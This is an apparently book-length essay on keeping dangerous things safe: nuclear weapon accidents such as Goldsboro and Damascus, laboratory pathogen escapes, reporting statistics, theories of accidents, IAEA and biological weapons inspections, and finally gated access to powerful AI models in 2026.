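In the 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of them leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died, and two bombs fell out. A detonation would have been 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

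The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 review by Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons. According to the review, this is what happened to the first bomb:

1. The disintegrating aircraft twisted the bomb bay and pulled out an arming pin that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell free, a generator began to supply it with power.
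3. Pressure switches responded to the falling altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode, because the crew also controlled a "ready-safe" switch from the cockpit, and nobody had moved it from "safe".

The second bomb's parachute stayed closed, and the bomb buried itself in mud. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the impact turned its switch to "armed" but damaged the electrical contacts needed for detonation. Searchers never recovered one part, which contained highly enriched uranium, and the government obtained the right to stop anyone from digging there.

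At the time the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who ran Sandia's weapons safety department, wrote a memo reviewing a popular account of the accident. He found errors, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power, but agreed that the escape had been narrow. Three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed. The aircraft's break-up disabled two and the fall set off a third, according to *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina*. Only the fourth remained, which Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". The public learned of the memo only in September 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

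In a film for Sandia's staff, engineers say the accident can be seen either as the bomb working exactly as designed or as every switch but one operating. They add that the ready-safe switch had moved inadvertently in about 30 other incidents. That is a worrying record for a last safeguard, though the figure cannot be turned into a probability because the engineers do not say how many times the switch had stayed in place.

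The crash was a common-mode error because it disabled several safety devices at once. Suppose each of four devices has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a crash. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 100 million. If the crash always disables three of them, the chance is 1 in 100, because only the fourth still has to fail.

The Air Force had already begun removing the cords that pulled out the pins, and Sandia's analysts urged it to hurry. But the Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the Pentagon stopped these flights only in 1968, after two more B-52s with nuclear weapons had crashed, one in Spain and one in Greenland.

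### A dropped socket in Arkansas

On 18 September 1980 an airman doing maintenance on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a metal socket weighing nearly 4 kilograms. It fell about 20 metres down the silo, bounced and pierced the missile's fuel tank. He had attached the socket to a ratchet, although a recent change to the instructions required a torque wrench.

Nobody could stop the leak. If the tank lost enough pressure, the missile might collapse, and its fuel would ignite on contact with the oxidiser in the next tank. The launch crew had no procedure for this and left the site. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), officers at the local base and at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska then spent hours deciding what to do. Early the next morning two airmen went in to measure the fuel vapour, and their superiors told them to switch on an exhaust fan. Soon afterwards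 the missile exploded, killing one of the airmen, David Livingston, and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the 9-megaton warhead out of the silo, but there was no nuclear detonation.

Local reporters had reached the site before the explosion, so the Air Force could not hide the accident, but it would not confirm that the missile carried a warhead. According to the National Security Archive, studies by Sandia's experts in the mid-1970s had already named four weapons that needed urgent attention because they might detonate in an accident. One was the B53 bomb, which shared its design with the Titan II's warhead.

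### Pathogens that escaped

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham who worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox, fell ill with the disease. She died in September, the last person known to have died of it. Her mother caught it and survived, and the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct to a room where Parker made telephone calls. But a court acquitted the university of a safety offence after its lawyers challenged this explanation, and the route remains uncertain.

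WHO inspectors had already warned the laboratory that its facilities fell short, and it was due to close at the end of the year. In 1966 another photographer who worked in the same part of the building had caught a milder form of smallpox. Nobody seriously investigated the laboratory as the source of that infection until Parker fell ill.

The deadliest known release from the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme was an accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a Soviet official who later defected, wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

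The story about the meat persuaded some Western scientists for years. But two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples and notes, and after Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to Sverdlovsk to interview the victims' families. The team mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Meselson and his colleagues published the map in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the release.

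The SARS epidemic killed nearly 800 people before health officials contained it in July 2003. Within a year the virus had infected staff at laboratories in three places:

- In Singapore a student who thought he was working with West Nile virus caught SARS in September 2003, because his samples contained both viruses.
- In Taiwan a military researcher caught it in December 2003 while cleaning up a spill. He flew to a conference in Singapore before he had symptoms.
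- In Beijing two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill in the spring of 2004. Investigators suspected virus that staff had tried to kill and had then handled in an ordinary laboratory without making sure it was dead.

The first two men recovered and infected nobody else. In Beijing, one of the researchers infected her mother, who had cared for her, and a hospital nurse. Nine people caught the disease and the mother died. Doctors recognised the outbreak only after the nurse became seriously ill. By then, the researcher had made long train journeys between Beijing and her home province.

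In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, developed foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely affects people but spreads fast among livestock. Scientists matched the virus to a 1967 strain that was no longer circulating in animals. A government institute and a vaccine company, Merial, both used that strain at their shared site in Pirbright, a few kilometres away. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, cracked drains and that lorries had carried contaminated mud off the site. The institute, the company and the government had known the drains needed work but had not agreed who would pay. Officials slaughtered more than 1,500 animals, and the outbreak cost the government and farmers about £150 million.

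In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta used an untested method to kill anthrax bacteria and sent samples to colleagues who worked without full protection. About 80 people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Staff discovered the mistake because some culture plates they had meant to destroy after a day stayed in an incubator for more than a week and grew bacteria. The same laboratory had also sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006.

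In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax spores in a sample the army had labelled as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which had irradiated its spores and then tested too little of each batch to be sure they were dead. About half the batches still in its stores contained live spores. Dugway had been sending out samples for more than a decade, and investigators traced them to nearly 200 laboratories across every American state and several other countries, though again nobody fell ill.

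Scientists and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19, so it does not count among these accidents.

### What the official counts measure

American laboratories must report every theft, loss or release of a select agent, whether or not they are registered to hold one. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. A "release" means that someone at work was exposed to the agent or that the agent got past the primary barriers meant to contain it, such as a safety cabinet. A "loss" means that a laboratory could not account for an agent.

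Only the registered organisations have a denominator:

| 2024 | Registered organisations | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reported | 83 | 190 |
| People given medical monitoring or treatment | 69 | 876 |
| Number of organisations | 230 | unknown |
| People approved for access | 8,902 | not applicable |

Registered organisations therefore reported about one release for every three organisations, or nine for every 1,000 people with access. The other laboratories are mostly hospital and diagnostic ones, which may not know what is in a patient's sample until they test it. On average, between four and five people needed medical attention after each of their releases, compared with fewer than one at registered organisations. People probably take more care when they know what they are handling, which is an argument for specialised custodians.

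These figures are totals of reports, regardless of harm, so a scratch from an infected animal and a failed ventilation system each count as one release. In 42 of the 273 cases the programme agreed that there was little or no risk of exposure, and none of the releases made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses turned out to be record-keeping errors, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth.

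It is also hard to tell whether laboratories are becoming more careful. The government counted 193 releases and eight losses in 2018, according to Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*. The rise to 273 could mean more accidents, more testing of patients or more honest reporting. It would be better to measure the rate per experiment or per hour of work than per person with access, but nobody publishes the number of experiments or hours.

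The counts miss accidents that laboratories do not report. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university did not report it. A campaign group uncovered the case the following year through a public records request, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. The counts also exclude strains that the government considers too weak to regulate. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching an exempt strain of plague. Because such deaths are excluded, the programme can accurately report that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003.

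Forgotten stocks, like the smallpox vials found in Bethesda, do not fit the definition of a loss, because nobody was trying to account for them. Until now people have reported such finds on the form for thefts, losses and releases, but the government plans to introduce a separate form, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*.

The greatest weakness of the counts is that they are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If an outbreak like Beijing's started in an American laboratory, it might add only one or two reports to the year's total. A long run of harmless needle pricks is weak evidence about how often such an outbreak will happen.

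### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however well people run them. He wrote it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. These systems have two properties:

- They are complex, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot see at the time.
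- They are tightly coupled, meaning that one step leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene.

Perrow thought that no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling well. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions strictly. Extra safety devices add complexity and may cause accidents of their own. He recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and restricting some other technologies, including genetic engineering.

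Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, where accidents were rarer than Perrow's theory would suggest. These organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, had colleagues check each other's work and rewarded people for reporting mistakes. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, and on a carrier's deck even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Researchers call such bodies high-reliability organisations.

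Goldsboro fits Perrow's theory well. The designers had treated the pins, switches and timers as separate precautions, but the break-up of one aircraft set them off in sequence, too fast for anyone to intervene. Damascus fits it only partly. The leak created conditions the crew had no instructions for, and the men at the silo had to wait for orders from officers hundreds of kilometres away, an example of the conflict Perrow describes between improvising and obeying. But the accident unfolded over about eight hours, so the coupling was looser than at Goldsboro.

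Most of the laboratory accidents were simpler. A missing filter, a cracked drain and an untested way of killing bacteria are ordinary failures that better management could have prevented. Perrow distinguished such accidents from the ones he considered inevitable. These failures support the Berkeley group's view of what safety requires, but they also show that eminent institutions with every reason to be careful may not meet those requirements. At Pirbright, nobody put safety ahead of a dispute over money, and the CDC repeated a mistake it had made in 2006.

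Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces should have been a favourable case for the Berkeley group, since they had plenty of money, disciplined staff and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to support the group's theory, so Sagan searched the archives for near misses.

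One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. The alarm was meant to make the bases safer, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired it wrongly, and it ordered pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

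Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, and argued that nuclear organisations learned less from their mistakes than the Berkeley group would expect. Officers who feared blame hid or played down errors, and secrecy kept units from learning from each other's mistakes. Leaders had political reasons to insist that the system was safe. Sverdlovsk is an extreme example of these problems, and the other anthrax cases show that they can also occur outside the armed forces.

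La Porte (1994) objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* that his group had only described some organisations that performed unusually well, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. He did not think the two approaches were rivals. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book and thought it had improved his own theory by paying more attention to power and group interests.

Later critics found fault with both schools. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained that Perrow's two properties were too vague to measure and that his theory explained very few accidents. The theory is also hard to refute, since a system that has run safely for decades may still fail tomorrow. The Berkeley approach is hard to refute too if its followers respond to each accident by deciding that the organisation was not highly reliable after all. In *Moving Beyond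 Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. At Goldsboro, the first bomb's parachute, timer and batteries all worked, which brought it closer to exploding.

The Berkeley group's methods also suit some custodians better than others. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and learns quickly from small errors. A weapons laboratory cannot practise with real crashes, and a virologist may not learn for a week that a glove leaked. Training and honest reporting probably prevent many ordinary laboratory accidents, but they offer less assurance against an event that has never happened.

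### Why no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident

No nuclear weapon is known to have caused an accidental nuclear explosion in the more than eighty years since the first nuclear test, partly because of how the weapons were designed. In the early 1950s, crews often kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb. In 1958, a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb on a family's land in South Carolina. The bomb had no core inside, so only its conventional explosives went off, damaging the house and injuring several people.

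That protection disappeared when the armed forces adopted weapons that had the nuclear material sealed inside and were ready to fire at short notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that it "approaches zero". A Sandia study the next year described safety less confidently, as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

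The designers tried to make the sealed weapons "one-point safe", meaning that if the conventional explosive went off at a single point, as in a fire or crash, it would not start a nuclear explosion. In the Spanish and Greenland crashes, the conventional explosives in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and the clean-up was long and expensive. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, which is good evidence for the design.

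Other escapes owed more to luck. At Goldsboro, the crash turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also happened to break the switch's contacts. In 1963 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented a nuclear explosion there. In September 1980, three days before the accident at Damascus, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground in North Dakota. It burned for about three hours, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the missiles.

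The accident record is too short to show that the risk of a nuclear explosion was tiny. The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had independently carried a 5 per cent chance of one, the chance of there being none in all 32 would still have been 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out only an average chance above about 9 per cent per accident. Some of the bombs had no core and could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so the limit for the rest is higher.

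According to the National Security Archive, officials set a much stricter standard in the late 1960s, requiring that the annual risk of an accidental detonation be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. Confirming this from experience alone would take about three million years without a detonation. Officials therefore have to rely on engineering analysis, but in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts admitted that they could not determine how unsafe some weapons would be in a severe accident.

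Senior officials reasoned that since no weapon had gone off, they could order more studies and wait for better designs. They treated past luck as proof of safety. According to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official, published by the National Security Archive (2022), the laboratory warned in 1974 that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed changes or retirement, and the government responded mostly with delays. Stevens also describes how some defence officials reacted angrily when Sandia's staff showed them a board of weapon parts burned and crushed in tests.

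The type of missile aboard the burning B-52 was one of the disputed weapons. In 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned it from bombers on peacetime alert, after Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. Stevens thought the public should understand that the risk of an accidental detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

The military accepted some of this risk so that it could respond quickly. A weapon ready to fire within minutes has fewer barriers to detonation than one whose parts are stored in separate buildings. Sandia's 1987 review concluded that as long as the Pentagon kept fully assembled weapons on alert, it could not claim to be doing everything possible to make them safe. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991, when the Soviet threat had faded enough for him to accept a slower response.

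## Inspection by outsiders

Soviet officials could blame the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat for 13 years because no outsider had the right to look inside the plant. Inspection gives outsiders that right, so they can check a custodian's claims. The public still has to trust the inspectors, who see only part of what goes on. But inspection makes lying harder, because a custodian's lie has to be consistent with the building, the records and the dust on the floor.

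### How nuclear safeguards work

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility. In a country that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, they work through these steps:

1. Declaration. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, describes the design of each facility, and reports changes.
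2. Design check. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings. A pipe or door that is not on the plans might be a way to remove material.
3. Inspection. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, then make sure the material is really there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation from outside the containers and send a few samples to a laboratory. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens this to auditing a bank.
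4. Seals and cameras. Almost 300 unattended instruments supplement these, and some send data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.
5. Environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth. Specks of uranium or plutonium in the dust can reveal work that the government did not declare.
6. Conclusion and report. Once a year the agency weighs everything it knows about a country and publishes a conclusion. If a serious question remains open, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The Board can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

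Environmental sampling is especially hard to cheat. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium but slowly produces it, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. It refused to let the inspectors into two suspected waste stores, which might have shown how much plutonium it had made. The inspectors had detected the false declaration but had no means of stopping the programme, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb.

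### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors went about twice a year to its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they correctly found all of it present. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and had declared none of this work. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities, so they did not take the inspectors into those buildings.

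More visits of the same kind would not have helped. If each visit has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a breach in a building the inspectors enter, five visits would raise that chance to 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent, but the chance would stay at zero for a building they never enter.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and allowed inspectors to go anywhere. That June they photographed lorries leaving a military site near Falluja with parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines of the kind the United States used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces surrounded them in a car park for four days, trying to get the papers back.

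Iraq later admitted that after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had also planned to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel that the IAEA inspected. The IAEA's visits were six months apart, so it might have learned of this too late.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, again with the right to go anywhere. The following March the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies, the governments that most distrusted Iraq, did not accept this finding and invaded anyway. American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

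### The Additional Protocol

In 1997, largely in response to Iraq, the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can sign on top of their ordinary safeguards. Countries that do must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. According to the IAEA, inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough if they are already there for an inspection.

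A day's notice is enough time to hide papers, but not to dismantle an enrichment plant or remove every trace of uranium. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the workshop in the meantime. The samples they eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium.

More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. For these countries, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. For most others, it can conclude this only about the material they have declared. It could have concluded the same about Iraq in 1990, when Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme.

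### Iran after the bombing

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 but kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. The IAEA could therefore estimate that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

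On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran notified the agency that day of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the day of the planned visit, and the United States soon joined in. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that no inspector has ever visited the plant and that the agency cannot confirm exactly where it is.

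The IAEA withdrew its inspectors later that month. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had escaped the bombing. Another war began in February 2026. In June, a memorandum to end that war raised hopes that inspections would resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By mid-November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The agency's inability to rule this out is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

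In September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The same step in 2006 led to a series of sanctions, but this time Russia and China voted against it, and they can veto any action by the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

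Iran's complaint has some force. Inspectors' reports can help an attacker choose targets, and other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors did not protect Iran. But bomb damage does not explain why Iran also keeps inspectors out of undamaged sites, and Iran is legally required to admit them whatever the agency says about the war.

The bombing also left the attackers with less information. Beforehand, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had. Now the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms is at one site and does not know how much of the rest survives. Even if inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct what happened while they were away. Georgia Tech describes the same loss of information in North Korea, which expelled inspectors in 2009. Since then, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings.

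### The recognised powers are checked least

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, and the IAEA visits a few of them. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspectors only at particular facilities, and North Korea accepts none. The IAEA therefore does not count the warheads, or the material set aside for them, in any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

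The United States and Russia used to check part of each other's arsenals. Under New START, each could inspect the other's long-range missiles, bombers and their bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty has expired.

There are reasons for this arrangement. Safeguards exist to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and a state legally allowed to have one breaks no rule by moving plutonium into its weapons programme. Inspectors at a nuclear power's sites might also learn how to design a warhead. The IAEA has only about 275 inspectors, so each visit to a nuclear power would leave less time for countries that might be building their first bomb.

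But weapons sites also need protection from theft, accidents and carelessness, and the treaty does not provide for outside inspectors to check this. The missing warheads at Minot and the break-in at Y-12 both happened in the United States, which the world relies on to look after thousands of weapons. Outsiders learned of these failures from officials, journalists and the intruders.

### A convention without inspectors

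The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member, which makes it fairer than the nuclear treaty, but it gives nobody the right to inspect. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Many do not send one, and nobody verifies those that arrive.

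British and American specialists visited four institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet network that hid the weapons programme, in January 1991. Ken Alibek, who helped to organise the deception, later described how the hosts used up the visitors' time with long speeches and meals. At Vector, in Siberia, a junior scientist let slip to the British inspector David Kelly that the institute was working with smallpox. Senior staff denied it. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, but they could not insist on seeing anything.

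The joint statement of September 1992, in which Russia said it had ended the programme, was supposed to settle such doubts. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open non-military biological sites to each other and to work out similar visits to military ones. Teams visited a few sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, including some belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, so the most important sites, such as the army's smallpox plant at Zagorsk, had not been inspected when the visits stopped.

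Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had been negotiating a system of inspection since 1995. Under the draft, governments would have declared their most important biological sites and accepted a limited number of visits, and any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach. The negotiations collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not accept the text even with amendments. He argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat, because legitimate laboratories use the same equipment as weapons makers, and that inspections might expose trade secrets and weaknesses in American biodefence.

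Mahley was right that an inspector can't expect to find an incriminating vial, but evidence of large-scale production is easier to find. In 1995 UN inspectors established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and that it could not account for some 17 tonnes. That July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors had unusual powers after the Gulf War, and a small secret laboratory would have left fewer traces. But the chance that inspectors will miss something is a weak reason to have no inspections. Few people would withdraw nuclear inspectors from a large reprocessing plant, even though accounting there can't reliably detect the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb.

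Secret defensive research causes a different problem, because it can look like weapons development. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see how easily terrorists could do it. American officials said the work was legal because its purpose was defensive, but a foreign inspector might have had difficulty verifying that purpose.

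As of 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other improvements, but they decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaints procedure to allege that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Neither that allegation nor the American assessment that Russia has an offensive programme has been verified.

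### Inspecting American laboratories

Inside the United States, inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program can enter any registered laboratory without warning. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), they visit before a laboratory can register, when it renews its registration every three years, and at least once in between. They read its safety and security plans, check its inventory and training records, examine the rooms and interview staff. One or two inspectors may finish a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

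The programme has a conflict of interest, because the two agencies that run it also own laboratories that it inspects. They are the CDC, part of the health department, and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). An inspector who finds a serious fault in his own employer's laboratory embarrasses that employer. To reduce the conflict, the agencies agreed that each would lead inspections of the other's laboratories. But GAO found that APHIS still led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories in 2015. Officials said they had overlooked the change. When APHIS inspected the CDC's laboratories, it sometimes relied on CDC inspectors for expertise it lacked.

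The conflict may also have affected enforcement. In an earlier review, quoted by HSToday, GAO found that the programme had referred several laboratories for further action after they failed to kill pathogens completely, but had not referred two similar incidents in 2014 at the health department, to which the CDC belongs.

The arrangement also has advantages. Inspectors can ask the agencies' own scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and the CDC was able to respond quickly to the army's live anthrax shipments in 2015. A fully separate agency would have to hire its own experts, who are hard to find.

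GAO also questioned how inspectors spent their time. Congress had created the programme in response to terrorism, so inspectors counted vials and checked that names matched across records, even when one said "Rob" and another "Robert". Experts told GAO that this did little to prevent theft, because pathogens multiply. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, while accidents kept happening. Officials admitted that checking whether a door has a lock is much easier than checking whether a scientist works safely.

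Inspectors can also miss an accident that has already happened. CDC inspectors visited Texas A&M University in February 2006, according to Claims Journal (2007), but a campaign group, not the inspectors, uncovered that year's unreported brucellosis case.

GAO made 11 recommendations, and the agencies carried out all of them. Before each inspection, they now check that neither agency is leading a review of its own laboratories. They also commissioned an outside review of the programme's independence, which was completed in 2019. They use risk scores to decide which laboratories need more attention. These changes help manage the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the programme is still inside the two agencies.

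Britain went further after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright in 2007. The agriculture department had licensed the site and was also a major customer of the institute there. On the recommendation of a government review, the independent Health and Safety Executive took over the inspections. GAO noted that British inspectors concentrate on safety and cover all potentially hazardous pathogens. The American programme covers only those on its list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that no general federal law on laboratory safety covers the rest, and that federal policy mostly leaves out privately funded research.

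### When inspection works

Inspection works only if there is something to observe, inspectors are independent and have a right of entry, and a breach has consequences. Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another.

Inspectors need to be able to see or measure some difference between a custodian who obeys the rules and one who does not. Chemical weapons meet this condition fairly well. Shells and tonnes of nerve agent are easy to count, so inspectors could watch governments destroy every stockpile they had declared, which they finished doing in 2023. A biological weapons programme is harder to recognise, but inspectors can ask about large fermenters and unexplained purchases. If cheating leaves no observable sign, an inspection may only make the cheat look more trustworthy.

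Inspectors must have the right to enter sites the custodian did not declare, with less notice than the custodian would need to remove evidence. That right is worth little if nobody can enforce it, as in Iran.

Inspectors should be independent of both the organisation they inspect and its enemies. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes to spy on the Iraqi government. When this became public in 1999, it appeared to confirm Iraq's claim that the inspectors were spies and gave other governments a reason to be wary of them. Outside evaluators of AI companies should have the same independence, but they may depend on the companies for access and money.

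An inspector's finding changes nothing unless someone acts on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares its proposed limits on computing power for AI with a tax system, which needs clear rules, collection and audits. People ignore rules that nobody enforces, and without audits they are tempted to evade the rules secretly. The Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory's registration, which stops its work. But the IAEA can only refer a country to the Security Council, where a single permanent member can block action against it.

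A penalty also has to end when the custodian complies. In the 1990s, American officials suggested that sanctions on Iraq would remain as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, which gave him less reason to satisfy the inspectors.

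## Who was allowed to use the strongest AI models in 2026

A scientist who works with a pathogen has to handle it, but people can use an AI model without having a copy. The model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore let many people use the model while keeping the weights to itself, and it can check their requests.

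Gated access means offering an AI model, or its riskiest functions, only to vetted users. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used it mainly to limit who could use their models' hacking skills. They withheld some models from the public and released others with safeguards that blocked many requests about computer security. They relaxed those safeguards for approved users.

### Fifty organisations in April

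On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted the makers of important software to fix its flaws first.

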